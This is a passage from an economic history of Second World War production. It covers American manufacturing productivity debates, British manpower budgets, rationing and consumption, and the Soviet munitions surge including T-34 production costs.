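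The yearly pattern fits this explanation, according to excerpts from Field's article on the blog Conversable Economist. Productivity dropped sharply in 1942 as factories replaced their machinery. It improved in 1943 as workers gained experience, but not enough to make up the loss. Another round of new products brought it down again in 1944, and demobilization lowered it further in 1945.

Shortages, including the loss of natural rubber, added to the disruption. German submarines stopped the fleet of 250 tankers that carried oil from Texas and Louisiana to the East Coast (Field 2026, *The Great Depression's Hidden Economic Miracle*). Hoarding made the shortages worse. Each time a shortage stopped a factory, productivity fell because the factory still had its machines and often its workers.

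There is some support for this in evidence from other American wars and military build-ups. The Bureau of Labor Statistics concluded in 1946 that output per hour in manufacturing had been lower in 1919 than in 1914. A 1998 study by Valerie Ramey and Matthew Shapiro, which Field cites, combined data from the Korean, Vietnam and Reagan-era build-ups and found that manufacturing productivity fell in the first years after each surge in military spending.

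### How many B-24s is a B-29 worth?

Year-by-year estimates for the war are much less certain than the comparison of 1941 with 1948, because they depend on how economists value new weapons. Field illustrates this with an imaginary economy that makes only heavy bombers, first the B-24 and then, after a pause to install new tools, the larger B-29.

Suppose the first B-24 takes 100 units of labour and capital and the last takes 40. The first B-29 then takes 300 units and the last takes 120. Costs fall by 60% during each production run, so an observer who looked at either bomber alone would see rapid progress. Whether the economy became more productive across the switch depends on how many B-24s one B-29 is worth:

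| Value of one B-29 | Resources per B-24 equivalent, last B-29 | Productivity compared with the last B-24 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 B-24s | 60 | 33% lower |
| 3 B-24s | 40 | The same |
| 4 B-24s | 30 | 33% higher |

The average B-29 cost about three times as much as the average B-24. If it was also three times as useful, there was no inflation in bomber prices. The B-29 had a longer range, a larger payload, a pressurized cabin and a computer-based system for aiming its guns. No number of B-24s could have replaced a B-29 on a raid beyond the B-24's range, but two might have been enough on a short raid.

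In peacetime, statisticians can ask car makers what a new feature cost to add, or use the prices of different computers to estimate what buyers will pay for more memory. Field argues that neither method would work for bombers, because bombers had only one buyer, the government, and faced no real market test. Wartime officials at the Commerce Department assumed that munitions prices had stayed flat.

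Field's solution, to adjust the value of munitions for inflation using consumer prices, has a weakness too. Suppose a plant learns to build 20 bombers with the labour that used to build 10, and the government, which pays the plant's costs, pays half as much for each bomber. The plant's value added stays the same, so its measured productivity does not change, even though it makes twice as many bombers.

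The prices used for munitions could affect the results considerably, since about 40% of manufacturing went into munitions in 1944. By a rough calculation, the entire fall in TFP from 1941 to 1944 would disappear if munitions prices that year were about 23% lower than Field's price indexes imply.

Field acknowledges the pricing problem but thinks the alternatives may be worse. By 1944, for example, statisticians estimated more than half of the Federal Reserve's index of industrial production by taking hours worked and scaling them up for assumed gains in productivity, so the index cannot show whether productivity rose. The pricing problem hardly affects the comparison of 1941 with 1948, because munitions were a small part of output in both years.

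### Why factories could improve while the sector declined

Suppose workers in a car plant each produce $10 worth of cars an hour. After the plant converts to aircraft engines, they each produce $5 worth an hour at first and $8 worth two years later, measured at constant prices. Their productivity has risen 60% since the conversion but is still 20% below its prewar level. If this happens in enough factories, productivity can rise on every new production line and still fall in manufacturing as a whole.

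Ilzetzki's finding that large orders made aircraft plants more productive is compatible with this, because it compares aircraft production lines only with each other.

The speed of a surge depends mostly on productivity gains inside war plants and on how much labour and capital the government can add. Lower productivity across the sector meant that the American surge needed more workers and machines, but output still rose enormously. The war's effect on long-run growth depends on whether it led peacetime factories to get more from the same resources. Field argues that it did not. He points out that this conclusion requires only that most of what manufacturers learned had little use afterwards, not that productivity fell during the war.

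### Gordon's case for lasting gains

The economist Robert Gordon argues that the war permanently raised American productivity. In *Distinguishing between secular stagnation and slow long-term growth*, he points out that the economy did not return to depression after government orders fell steeply in 1945, and that output per hour was higher in 1950 than in 1944. In his 2016 book *The Rise and Fall of American Growth*, he argues that firms throughout manufacturing, like the shipyards, had found better ways to produce under pressure, and that "people do not forget".

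Gordon's main statistical evidence is that economy-wide TFP grew almost twice as fast in the 1940s as in the 1930s. Field (2017), in *The Impact of World War II on the Growth of U.S. Potential*, objects that Gordon divides the decades at 1940, when nearly 15% of workers were unemployed. Measured productivity tends to be low in a slump because firms keep machines and staff they are not fully using. Growth up to 1940 therefore looks too slow, and growth from 1940 includes the recovery.

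| TFP growth per year, whole economy | Depression period | War period |
|---|---|---|
| Gordon: 1930–40 and 1940–50 | 1.8% | 3.4% |
| Field: 1929–41 and 1941–48 | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| Field, adjusted for unemployment in 1941 | 3.3% | 1.8% |
| Field, also using Gordon's changes to capital | 2.8% | 1.7% |

Changing the years alone removes Gordon's contrast, but it leaves the two periods about equal. Field's finding of much slower growth across the war depends on the adjustment for unemployment, which was still just under 10% in 1941. Field assumes that each percentage-point fall in unemployment temporarily adds about 1% to TFP. That may be too much for 1941 if factories were already at capacity late that year, as Gordon and Krenn estimate.

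Even on Field's figures, productivity rose in the economy as a whole. The main gains outside manufacturing came in wholesale and retail trade, railways, and electricity and gas supply, which had to manage with little new equipment during the war. Field suggests that their improvements lasted because, unlike munitions makers, they provided much the same services after the war as before it.

### What remained useful after 1945

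Aircraft makers could have learned how to build a particular model, how to build aircraft in general, or how to run any factory better. Field thinks the gains from this learning were large for particular models, moderate for aircraft in general, and almost absent for manufacturing as a whole.

American manufacturers built more than 5,000 each of 21 wartime aircraft models, and had stopped making 15 of them by the end of 1945. Only four military models have passed 5,000 since. The B-52, the best-known American heavy bomber of the Cold War, had a run of 742. The shipyards may have forgotten little about building Liberty ships, as Thompson found, but there was no demand for another 2,700 of them.

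Much of the equipment was equally specialized. Manufacturers mass-produced tanks and aircraft with machine tools designed for a single task, and scrapped most of these tools when they returned to civilian work. The government's stock of surplus goods reached $14.4 billion in mid-1946.

Some wartime investment did last, including a synthetic rubber industry, oil pipelines from Texas to the East Coast, and a sevenfold increase in aluminium capacity between 1939 and 1943. But the war displaced other investment. Public capital such as roads, bridges and water systems grew by 0.15% a year from 1941 to 1948, compared with 4.17% from 1929 to 1941.

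In a 2025 symposium on Field's book in the journal *Social Science History*, Rockoff largely accepts Field's argument but suggests that success in the war made engineers more confident and companies more willing to fund research. Rockoff's father, a rubber chemist who advised the War Production Board, filed an average of 0.8 successful patent applications a year before Pearl Harbor, 0.5 during the war and 1.8 from 1946 to 1960. The later patents did not seem to use anything learned in the war, and Rockoff thinks the increase was probably due mainly to the growth of his father's company. Field replies that any effect on confidence is hard to assess, and that overconfidence may have contributed to the Bay of Pigs invasion and the Vietnam War.

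Mitch (2025), in *Comments on Alexander Field*, also finds the book's main argument convincing but asks what the actual mobilization should be compared with. It could be compared with a better-run mobilization, perhaps with a different mix of private firms, civilian officials and the military. Field instead compares it with a world without the war, in which manufacturing TFP would have kept growing as fast as it did in the 1930s.

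Field's comparison is demanding. Manufacturing TFP growth had already slowed from 5.1% a year in the 1920s to about 3% between 1929 and 1941, and it averaged only 1.5% from 1949 to 1973. If it would have slowed in the 1940s even without the war, the war reduced productivity by less than the comparison implies.

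## British war production and the squeeze on civilian consumption

Britain mobilized for war earlier than the United States and asked much more of its civilians. Military spending rose from 15% of national spending in 1939 to 53% in 1941, and stayed close to that until 1944. Britain produced 8,600 combat aircraft in 1940 and 22,700 in 1944.

### Rearmament and the shadow factories

Britain started to rearm in 1935, after dropping the assumption that no major war would break out within ten years. According to Harrison's 1988 article, ministers still feared financial instability more than a German attack. Until March 1938, rearmament was not supposed to interfere with normal trade. Defence spending was only 7% of national income that year. Most of the money went to the navy and the air force, and the government refused to equip a large army until Germany occupied Prague in March 1939.

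Britain's aircraft industry was too small for the air force the country wanted. From 1936 the government paid for and owned "shadow factories", which car makers such as Austin and Rover managed. These firms made engines and airframes that aircraft companies had designed, so their managers learned the work before the war. The American government adopted a similar arrangement four years later with the Defense Plant Corporation.

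British aircraft output was already growing quickly when the war began. Factories completed 1.8 million pounds of aircraft, by structure weight, in the first quarter of 1938 and 7.5 million in the third quarter of 1939, according to official statistics compiled in *A volume index of the total munitions output of the United Kingdom* (Harrison, 1989). Machine tool output grew from fewer than 20,000 in 1935 to nearly 100,000 in 1942. Britain also imported more than 33,000 from the United States in 1940, which let it equip factories sooner than its own toolmakers could have.

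In May 1940 the new prime minister, Winston Churchill, created a Ministry of Aircraft Production under the newspaper owner Lord Beaverbrook, who disliked committees and formal programmes. Aircraft output by weight was 77% higher in the second quarter of 1940 than in the first. Factories must have started building many of those aircraft before the ministry existed, although many people credited Beaverbrook with the increase. Output rose another 16% in the third quarter and fell 12% in the fourth.

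Harrison reports a historian's conclusion that existing factories, aircraft designs and production programmes may have mattered more than Beaverbrook did. The defeat of France also gave everyone a reason to work harder. Beaverbrook's methods may have harmed other war industries by taking resources from them.

### How fast munitions output grew

During the war, the economist Austin Robinson compiled a secret index of total munitions output for the Ministry of Production. He needed results by Monday morning, so he used quick approximations, such as counting shipyard workers instead of finished warships. Harrison later revised the index and extended it back to 1939.

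The revised index combines army equipment, aircraft and warships according to how many people worked on each. It also adjusts the weight of aircraft for the labour needed to build them. A Stirling bomber, for example, weighed 11 times as much as a Spitfire fighter but took only five times as many hours to build. The index does not adjust for improvements in quality, so it probably understates growth in the weapons' value.

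The last row of this table averages Harrison's quarterly figures for each year. The other rows come from Harrison's 1998 comparison of the war economies.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat aircraft | 8,600 | 13,200 | 17,700 | 21,200 | 22,700 |
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 1,400 | 4,800 | 8,600 | 7,500 | 4,600 |
| Major naval vessels | 148 | 236 | 239 | 224 | 188 |
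| All munitions, 1941 = 100 | – | 100 | 165 | 194 | 190 |

Quarterly munitions output peaked in early 1944 at 6.5 times its level in the last quarter of 1939. Most of the proportional growth came early. Output had quadrupled by the first quarter of 1942, and for most of that year it was within 15% to 18% of the peak. Annual output was 1.65 times the previous year's in 1942, 1.17 times in 1943 and 0.98 times in 1944.

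Extra workers account for a little under half of the later growth. The workforce on orders for the three departments that supplied the armed forces grew by half, from about 2.6 million in early 1941 to 3.9 million in early 1944. Output grew 2.4-fold, so output per worker rose by roughly 60%. This calculation does not allow for changes in working hours or in the use of imported parts, but it suggests that British war factories, like American aircraft plants, became considerably more productive.

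### Manpower budgets

At first the Treasury tried to limit the war effort to what Britain could afford. It promoted exports because the country needed dollars to buy American weapons and machinery. After Churchill became prime minister, War Cabinet committees that allotted labour, materials and shipping replaced the Treasury at the centre of planning. The government could always borrow or create more pounds, but welders who joined the army were no longer available to build ships.

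In the early years, war factories ran short of one thing after another, including skilled workers, machine tools and the right kinds of steel. Time and better organization could overcome each of these shortages. The lasting limit was the total number of people, according to "Manpower", a chapter of the official history *British War Economy* (Hancock and Gowing, 1949). Between 1939 and 1943, the number of women in work rose by 2.2 million, almost six times the increase in the whole working population. By 1943, about 45% of the working population was in the armed forces or in war-related industries.

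The government responded with the manpower budget, which set how many people each part of the war effort could have. Every July, officials counted unemployment insurance books to find how many people worked in each industry. The armed forces and the supply departments then said how many more they needed, and the Ministry of Labour estimated how many it could find.

Until 1942 the ministry had mostly taken the departments' demands for labour as given and looked for people to meet them. That autumn, the departments asked for nearly 2.7 million more people for the 18 months to December 1943. Officials thought they might find 1.87 million, but only by lowering civilian living standards further than they were prepared to recommend. They settled on about 1.6 million and cut the demands to fit.

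| Thousands of people, July 1942 to December 1943 | Requested | Cut | Allotted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navy and shipbuilding | 509 | 75 | 434 |
| Army and its suppliers | 957 | 606 | 351 |
| Air force and aircraft production | 1,075 | 325 | 750 |
| Civil defence | 0 | 75 | −75 |
| Other | 135 | 19 | 116 |
| Total | 2,676 | 1,100 | 1,576 |

Churchill proposed the cuts, which protected aircraft production and the fight against submarines. The army and its suppliers lost nearly two-thirds of the manpower they had requested, and the air force had to plan for 57 fewer squadrons in 1943. The choice resembled the American dispute over feasible production that autumn, except that British ministers were allocating manpower rather than money.

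The budget was less exact than the table suggests. When aircraft output fell short in 1942, the Ministry of Aircraft Production blamed a lack of workers, and the Ministry of Labour replied that aircraft firms were wasting those they had. An inquiry failed to settle the argument but established that employers' estimates of how many workers they needed were unreliable. The budget was useful because it forced the departments to fit their combined plans to the number of people available.

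Without such a plan, coal mining lost workers early in the war to the army and to better-paid munitions work. In early 1942 miners' earnings ranked about 59th among some 100 industries, and the government had to bring more than 36,000 former miners back to the pits, many at much lower wages. A large pay award that June moved miners to 23rd place. Even so, coal output fell from 231 million tons in 1939 to 183 million in 1945.

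### Why output levelled off after 1943

By the summer of 1943, Britain could no longer expand its armed forces and munitions industries together. Harrison estimates that each soldier needed roughly one worker in the defence industries and two in the civilian economy producing food, clothing and other necessities. Moving more factory workers into the army would have left soldiers short of weapons, and moving more civilian workers into munitions would have left munitions workers short of food and clothes.

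The labour limit explains why total output stopped growing, but output of some types of weapon fell because planners wanted fewer of them. They believed the army already had most of its basic equipment, so its suppliers could release workers. Output of army equipment peaked in early 1943 and fell 12% over the next year, while aircraft output, adjusted for the labour required, rose 30%. Tank production therefore fell partly because planners chose to build more aircraft.

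American supplies made this decision easier. By 1944 almost 40% of Britain's armaments came from overseas. Britain was also preparing for the invasion of France, and the munitions index excludes the airfields Britain built for American forces.

Aircraft output turned down as well after early 1944. By the last quarter of that year, total munitions output was 18% below its peak.

### Keynes's plan and forced saving

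More work in war factories raised total wages without putting more goods in the shops. In 1939 the economist John Maynard Keynes proposed a way to deal with this in *How to Pay for the War*.

Suppose a country produces £100 of goods and the government takes £50 of them for the war. Households earn £100, pay £25 in tax and save £15. They try to spend the remaining £60 on the £50 of goods left for them, so prices tend to rise by about 20%. Keynes called the extra £10 the "inflationary gap".

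The Treasury had traditionally asked how much tax people would be willing to pay. Keynes wanted it to start from national income, work out how much spending it had to remove, and set taxes accordingly. The government could treat part of the extra tax as deferred pay and return it after the war. Workers would then consume less during the war but keep a claim on later output, and spending their refunds would support the economy if a slump followed.

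The 1941 budget was the first to use national accounts and the inflationary gap. The government adopted deferred pay only on a small scale by promising to repay part of the additional income tax as "post-war credits". It relied more on ordinary taxes. By 1941/42 the standard rate of income tax was 50%, double the rate four years earlier, and a tax on profits above their peacetime level had reached 100%. In 1945 taxes amounted to 36% of national income, according to *Blood, toil, high taxes and jobs for all* (Coyle, 1995).

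Tax revenue covered 35% of central government spending in 1940 and 52% in 1944. The government borrowed most of the rest from its own citizens, and much of this lending was forced saving, as in the United States. Broadberry and Harrison's collection reports that long-term domestic debt financed about 65% of the deficit from 1939 to 1945 and short-term debt another 30%. Creating money covered about 6%.

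Consumer prices rose by a little under half between 1939 and 1945, although the money supply doubled. In the First World War, prices and the money supply had both roughly doubled. Broadberry and Howlett cite research that attributes the smaller rise in prices to taxation, government bonds and ration coupons.

The comparison is a little too favourable, because the government held down the official cost-of-living index with subsidies, mostly for food, which grew from £72 million in 1940 to £215 million in 1944. Price controls were also weak for many inessential goods, and hidden inflation probably affected the British figures as it did the American ones.

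### Rationing by coupon and by points

With price controls but no rationing, the first people in the queue would have bought everything. The government had 50 million ration books ready when war broke out. Under the basic system, each person could buy a fixed amount of particular foods, such as sugar or butter.

Fixed rations work well for foods that nearly everyone eats, but badly when there are many different goods and only a little of each. In 1941 the government therefore added a points system. If each person has 20 points a month, and a tin of salmon requires 16 points and a tin of beans four, one shopper can buy salmon and beans while another buys five tins of beans. If salmon runs short, officials can raise the number of points it requires, which discourages buyers without favouring the rich.

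By the spring of 1945, rationing covered about half of consumer spending on goods, valued at prewar prices, or a third if services are included. Compliance seems to have been better than in other countries. Geofrey Mills and Hugh Rockoff, whose research Broadberry and Howlett summarize, attribute this more to Britain's wider controls and the resources it devoted to enforcing them than to public spirit, which some writers credit.

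The government left some goods unrationed for practical or political reasons. People could eat in canteens and restaurants without coupons, although the government capped the price of restaurant meals at five shillings. Ministers kept tobacco imports high enough to meet demand because they thought a shortage would damage morale. They dropped a plan to ration household fuel in 1942, partly because of public opposition.

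Household goods were especially hard to ration, because families bought pans and bedding rarely and already owned very different amounts. Officials calculated that, after priority claims, a general ration of bedding, crockery, cutlery and similar goods would be worth about 1¾ pence per person a week. They gave up the idea and reserved some of these goods for people in special need.

### Utility goods and the closing of civilian factories

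The government first limited how much of a broad class of goods manufacturers could supply to the home market. This saved labour and materials but let firms choose which products within the class to make. Many preferred profitable luxuries to cheap necessities, and by late 1941 the country was short of pans, kettles and buckets (Hancock and Gowing, 1949, *The Civilian Economy*).

Officials responded with the Utility scheme, under which firms made clothes, and later furniture and other goods, to government specifications. Standard designs could save cloth or timber and allow longer production runs. They also made price control possible, because inspectors could not enforce a maximum price for "a coat" when every coat was different. The government removed sales tax from Utility clothing to make it cheaper still.

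From 1942 the Board of Trade, the ministry responsible for civilian industry, used surveys and sales figures to work out how many of each type of garment the country needed. It limited potteries to plain, undecorated ware and banned many products, including jewellery, metal toys and bird cages. New furniture went only to groups such as newly married couples and families who had lost their homes to bombing.

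The scheme's specifications were often too loose to stop quality from falling. Maximum prices had to cover the costs of inefficient firms, which could leave efficient ones with large profits.

In a parallel programme called "concentration of industry", the government moved civilian production into fewer factories, which ran closer to capacity. Three half-empty hosiery mills, for example, might become one full mill and two buildings for war work. The Federation of British Industries estimated that concentration released 61.2 million square feet of space and 255,900 workers, equivalent to about 6% of the munitions workforce at the end of 1943.

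Shops and delivery services resisted similar changes. In 1942 a committee proposed that some shopkeepers close voluntarily and that those who stayed open compensate them. The press, the trade and Parliament objected, and the government rejected the plan. Several bakers could still deliver bread in the same street, though only three times a week.

### How much consumption fell

The best measure of what civilians gave up comes from an official committee of British, American and Canadian experts, whose report is Copeland (1945), in *Impact of the war on civilian consumption in the United Kingdom*. The committee valued purchases at prewar prices as far as it could. Hancock and Gowing reprint its results:

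| British purchases per person | Change, 1938 to 1944 |
|---|---|
| Food | −11% |
| Clothing and footwear | −34% |
| Metal and electrical household goods | −82% |
| Other household goods | −51% |
| Motor vehicles and their running costs | −95% |
| Fuel and power | −2% |
| Alcohol and tobacco | +8% |
| Public transport | +13% |
| Amusements | +10% |
| Rent, rates and water | +9% |
| All consumer goods and services | −16% |

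The figures for household goods, public transport and amusements end in 1943, and those for metal and electrical goods start in 1935. The same committee estimated that American consumption per person rose 16% from 1939 to 1944, although Higgs and others later argued that such estimates miss hidden inflation.

The committee's 16% fall for Britain matches the earlier estimate from Broadberry and Howlett's figures, but this is partly a coincidence. Their figures measure total consumption between 1938 and 1943, while the committee's are for purchases per civilian up to 1944.

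Losses varied widely around this average. Households that already had a wardrobe or saucepan could manage for years without a new one, so shortages hurt a family that had just lost its home much more than a family with full cupboards. The committee's figures also do not fully reflect lower quality and lack of choice. The 9% rise under rent did not mean better housing. Builders had put up almost no new homes since 1939, and at the end of 1942 about 2.5 million families were living in bombed houses that had received only basic repairs.

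Most of the fall in consumption had happened by 1941. Total purchases were slightly lower in 1942 and 1943 and slightly higher in 1944. Yet average munitions output was 90% higher in 1944 than in 1941, while GDP and the military burden were almost the same in both years.

Several changes could explain how munitions output grew so much without another large cut in consumption. Output per worker rose in war factories, and more people moved into them. Early military spending had also paid for more building work. Construction fell from £470 million in 1941 to £290 million in 1944, even before adjusting for inflation, which released labour and materials. Cutting consumption freed resources for the first part of the surge, but later growth depended more on how Britain used its resources.

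### Food and health

Before the war, Britain imported about 70% of its food. Between 1939 and 1942, shipping shortages helped cut imports of animal feed by 94%, butter by 69% and wheat by a third. Farmers ploughed up pasture to grow crops, because a field feeds more people when it grows wheat or potatoes than when it feeds cattle. From 1939 to 1943, the grain harvest rose 81% and the potato harvest 96%, while meat production fell 36%.

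The value of food consumption could fall 11% without widespread hunger partly because families could get the same number of calories from cheaper food, by eating more potatoes and less meat. Hancock and Gowing conclude that rations generally remained adequate and reasonably varied, because ministers strongly resisted cuts that might damage health or the ability to work. Children and expectant mothers had priority for some foods.

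Health worsened in the first years of the war and then improved. In England and Wales, about 53 of every 1,000 babies died before their first birthday in 1938, 60 in 1941 and 45 in 1944. Food policy probably helped, but full employment also raised the incomes of poor families, and doctors had new drugs against infection. The improvement still shows that a large fall in measured consumption need not damage health if the government protects essential goods.

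### Who and what paid for the war

Broadberry and Howlett's figures show roughly where the extra resources for government spending came from. With 1938 GDP set at 100, government spending rose from 13.5 in 1938 to about 63 in 1943. Of this increase of about 50, 27 came from growth in GDP and about 13 from a fall in household consumption. Lower investment and higher net imports must have supplied the remaining 10 or so.

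| Source of the increase in government spending, 1938 to 1943 | Amount (1938 GDP = 100) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Higher output | 27 | 54% |
| Lower household consumption | 13 | 26% |
| Lower investment and higher net imports | 10 | 20% |
| Total | 50 | 100% |

The last row is difficult to divide between net imports and lower investment. Harrison puts net imports at 5% of national income in 1938 and 10% in 1943, which would mean they account for most of the row. But import prices rose faster than other prices, so the quantity of imports grew less than those percentages imply, and investment fell more. A reasonable guess is that each supplied between 5% and 15% of the increase.

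These accounts may understate foreign help, because Broadberry and Howlett's government budget figures leave out Lend-Lease. Foreign supply has a larger role in their balance of payments figures. From 1939 to 1945, Britain had a current account deficit of £10 billion, which is roughly what it bought and received from abroad beyond what it earned there. The deficit equalled about a third of central government spending, or 28% if all the government's net borrowing abroad is added to the spending total.

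Britain covered the £10 billion in three main ways:

- **Lend-Lease and other government borrowing**, mostly from the United States, supplied £5.4 billion after subtracting what Britain lent to its allies.
- **New debts to other countries** supplied £3.4 billion. India and Egypt were among the largest creditors.
- **Sales of foreign investments** supplied £1.1 billion.

By mid-1940 Britain was selling its North American assets cheaply to pay for American goods, and by early 1941 it had run out of gold and dollars. Congress passed the Lend-Lease Act that March. Britain no longer had to earn dollars to pay for every American machine or shipment of food, so it could move workers from export industries into munitions. Merchandise exports fell from £440 million in 1939 to £234 million in 1943, and by even more after adjusting for higher prices.

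Britain emerged from the war much poorer, even though the United States later forgave most of its Lend-Lease debt. Broadberry and Howlett estimate that Britain lost 18.6% of its prewar national wealth, not counting the loss of life. Only about a quarter of the lost wealth was due to bombing and sunken ships, and the rest to selling foreign assets, borrowing abroad and exporting gold and silver.

Their estimate has no separate entry for houses and machines that wore out and were not replaced. Hancock and Gowing think that the cuts in consumption were probably about right, but that some cuts in investment went too deep because the war lasted six years instead of three.

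## The Soviet munitions surge, 1941 to 1944

Unlike Britain, which the English Channel protected from invasion, the Soviet Union had to expand its war industry while the German army was overrunning its territory. Germany invaded on 22 June 1941, and by the end of that year Soviet industrial production was about half its prewar level, according to an official report that Harrison (1994) quotes in *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II*. Soviet factories still built almost four times as many tanks in 1942 as in 1941.

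### Preparation before the invasion

The Soviet wartime surge started from a munitions industry that was already large. Defence spending rose from 8% of GNP in 1937 to 17% in 1940, when the United States was spending 2%, and munitions output grew roughly 2.5-fold over the same period. Plants that specialized in aircraft, tanks, guns or ammunition employed about 1.8 million people. Hundreds of civilian factories also supplied ammunition, tank parts and special steels, which gave them some experience of arms work before they had to convert.

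Ministries, towns and workplaces had plans for switching to war production. But officials had to assume that the Red Army would soon be advancing, so they could not plan realistically for a retreat. Harrison (2009), in *Industry and the Economy*, considers much of this planning superficial or fanciful. He still thinks it helped, because people expected to act at once when war came and did not wait for instructions.

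Soviet factories built nearly 30,000 tanks and more than 40,000 military aircraft between 1930 and 1940, but the army lost many of them in the first weeks of fighting or found that they did not work. The experience of building these weapons may have been more useful than the weapons themselves. Until the mid-1930s, craftsmen in arms plants kept making small improvements to approved designs. Each change interrupted production, and a ball from one factory might not fit a socket from another. The government forced the plants to adopt standard, interchangeable parts, and Harrison thinks the later surge would have been impossible without this.

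Soviet industry had few idle workers in 1940, but it was using its existing workforce badly. Output per hour fell by nearly a fifth between 1939 and 1941, according to *Industrial mobilisation for World War II* (Harrison, 2000). The likely causes include political purges, shortages and the rush to rearm. Factories could therefore raise output quickly by organizing work better.

### Moving the factories east

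Many arms plants stood in the west and south, close to their suppliers but exposed to invasion. Because the war plans had not allowed for losing these regions, officials had to improvise. On the second day of the war, Joseph Stalin told the managers of a Leningrad tank factory to look into moving to the Urals. On the third day, he ordered the evacuation of the country's main rolling mill for tank armour and set up a committee to organize the removal of industry from the war zone.

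By the end of 1941, railways had carried the equipment of more than 1,500 enterprises eastward, and a smaller evacuation followed in 1942. Nearly half the factories went to the Urals, and most of the others went to the Volga region, western Siberia, Kazakhstan and central Asia. The move took about a million wagonloads and, on a rough estimate, involved up to an eighth of Soviet industrial assets.

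Moving a factory too early meant losing weeks of production, but the whole factory was lost if it moved too late. Trains carrying machinery east also competed for track with trains taking supplies to the front. Many destinations had too little power, housing or labour for the plants that arrived.

The time needed to restart production varied widely. One works that left Kharkov in October 1941 was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. Other plants that moved that year were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers. At Chelyabinsk in the Urals, the manager Vasilii Emelianov needed a heavy press to make tank turret parts. He thought installing it would have taken four to six months in peacetime, but workers who ate and slept on site had it running within two weeks. Emelianov told this story in a Soviet book celebrating the home front, so it may be a flattering example.

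In the third quarter of 1941, before most of the evacuation, factories produced two or three times as many munitions as in the first quarter. They worked longer hours and used spare capacity, and civilian plants that had made weapons before began making them again. But later in the year, output of aircraft, shells and the heavier tanks fell. In December, aircraft factories met only two-fifths of their target, and engine factories only a quarter of theirs. Rapid growth in output of light tanks and some types of gun partly made up for the losses until total output began to rise again in 1942.

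### Converting tractor and engineering works

In September 1941 the government created a separate ministry for tanks, and in November one for mortars. Both took over engineering works from civilian ministries. Factories building the T-34, the main Soviet medium tank, came to include the Stalingrad Tractor Factory, a former tractor works at Chelyabinsk, and the heavy machinery maker Uralmash. Such plants already had large foundries and machine shops, and the tractor works had experience with engines and tracks.

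Much of the conversion began without detailed orders. Harrison finds that local managers started to switch production, and sometimes to evacuate, before they had permission from Moscow. In the first 18 months, the government directed the production of a few essentials, such as aircraft and tanks, and told everyone else to rely on local resources. This produced weapons quickly, but nobody was coordinating arms production with the supplies of steel, coal and power it depended on.

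### How much output grew

The table combines full-year figures for 1940 and 1941 from the 2000 study with Harrison's comparison of the war economies for later years.

| | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 2,800 | 6,600 | 24,400 | 24,100 | 29,000 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,300 | 12,400 | 21,700 | 29,900 | 33,200 |
| Guns | 15,000 | 41,000 | 127,000 | 130,000 | 122,000 |
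| Major naval vessels | 33 | 62 | 19 | 13 | 23 |

Soviet factories built 4,800 tanks in the second half of 1941, about 800 a month. The monthly average rose to about 2,000 in 1942, stayed there in 1943 and reached 2,400 in 1944, so three-quarters of the increase came within about a year of the invasion. Gun output followed a similar path, while aircraft output grew more gradually, by 38% in 1943 and 11% in 1944. Total war production was within 5% of its peak by the last quarter of 1942.

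The Soviet Union concentrated on land and air weapons and almost stopped building warships. It also cut back on some weapons once it had made large numbers of them. Mortar output, for example, fell from 230,000 in 1942 to 7,000 in 1944.

Harrison (1989), in *The volume of Soviet munitions output, 1937-1944*, estimates that total munitions output quadrupled between 1940 and 1944. The official Soviet index rose only 2.5-fold, but Harrison found that it followed spending in current rubles almost exactly, so it missed a fall of about 40% in weapons prices over the period. Dividing 2.5 by 0.6 to correct for this gives roughly 4. Harrison's estimate leaves out most improvements in quality, but it does account for the shift from light tanks to heavier ones. This is why armoured vehicle output rises nearly 18-fold by value at 1941 prices but only about tenfold by number.

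These estimates are reliable only if factories reported their output honestly. The Soviet historian B. V. Sokolov argued in 1988 that they had not. He estimated the army's losses of tanks and aircraft by adding imports to reported output and subtracting the change in the army's stocks. The resulting figures were often two or three times German losses, which he thought was too high to be true.

Harrison replies that Soviet commanders did waste tanks on this scale, for instance by sending them to assault large cities. Military inspectors in the arms factories checked the quantity and quality of output. Managers also reported failures openly, as when aircraft production fell far short in December 1941. These are good reasons to doubt that factories invented output on a large scale, although inspectors could have missed smaller exaggerations.

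### Few models and long runs

Soviet commanders were willing to accept less variety and less frequent improvements in exchange for more weapons. In 1944 Soviet factories made 18 types of aircraft and six types of armoured vehicle, including tanks. According to the military history blog Weapons and Warfare, tanks and self-propelled guns used just three basic chassis, and manufacturers changed a design only if the change made it simpler or cheaper to build. Paintwork was poor and welding was often crude. The army cared more about whether conscripts could use a weapon in rough conditions than about its finish.

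A few Soviet aircraft factories achieved mass production on a huge scale, while many others still worked in fairly small batches. From 1941 to 1945, 34 factories built about 143,000 aircraft of 23 models. Counting each model at each factory separately, there were 70 production runs. The longest produced 15,099 Il-2 ground-attack aircraft at one factory. The eight longest runs supplied 60% of all the aircraft and averaged nearly 11,000 each, but the other 62 averaged only about 900.

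### The T-34

Factory 183 in Kharkov designed the T-34 and began to build it in 1940. After the evacuation, the factory restarted at Nizhny Tagil in the Urals, where it completed its first tank on 18 December 1941. According to the Russian site www1.ru (2026), T-34 assembly had depended heavily on the experience of individual craftsmen. In January 1942, engineers at Nizhny Tagil began to reorganize it into flow lines, in which some workshops made parts, others put together larger units and the rest carried out later stages of assembly. The factory eventually sent 25 to 30 tanks a day to the front.

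The new system took time to work, and the factory missed its production target for the first three months of 1942. Engineers also reduced the work the design required. According to Military Review's *T-34*, they simplified 770 parts and eliminated another 5,641, along with 206 items that the factory had bought from suppliers. The standard time for machining a hull fell from 260 hours to 80.

Tank Archives' *T-34 Prices* (2018) reproduces estimates of the T-34's cost at each factory, made by two specialists in the tank's history. The table gives them in thousands of rubles. An asterisk marks the T-34-85, a later version with a larger gun.

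| Factory | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factory 183 (Kharkov, then Nizhny Tagil) | 433 | 252 | 162 | 137 | 142* |
| Factory 112 | – | 286 | 210 | 179 | 175* |
| Factory 174 | – | – | 313 | 211 | 178* |
| Stalingrad Tractor Factory | – | 309 | 179 | – | – |
| Chelyabinsk | – | – | 200 | 176 | – |

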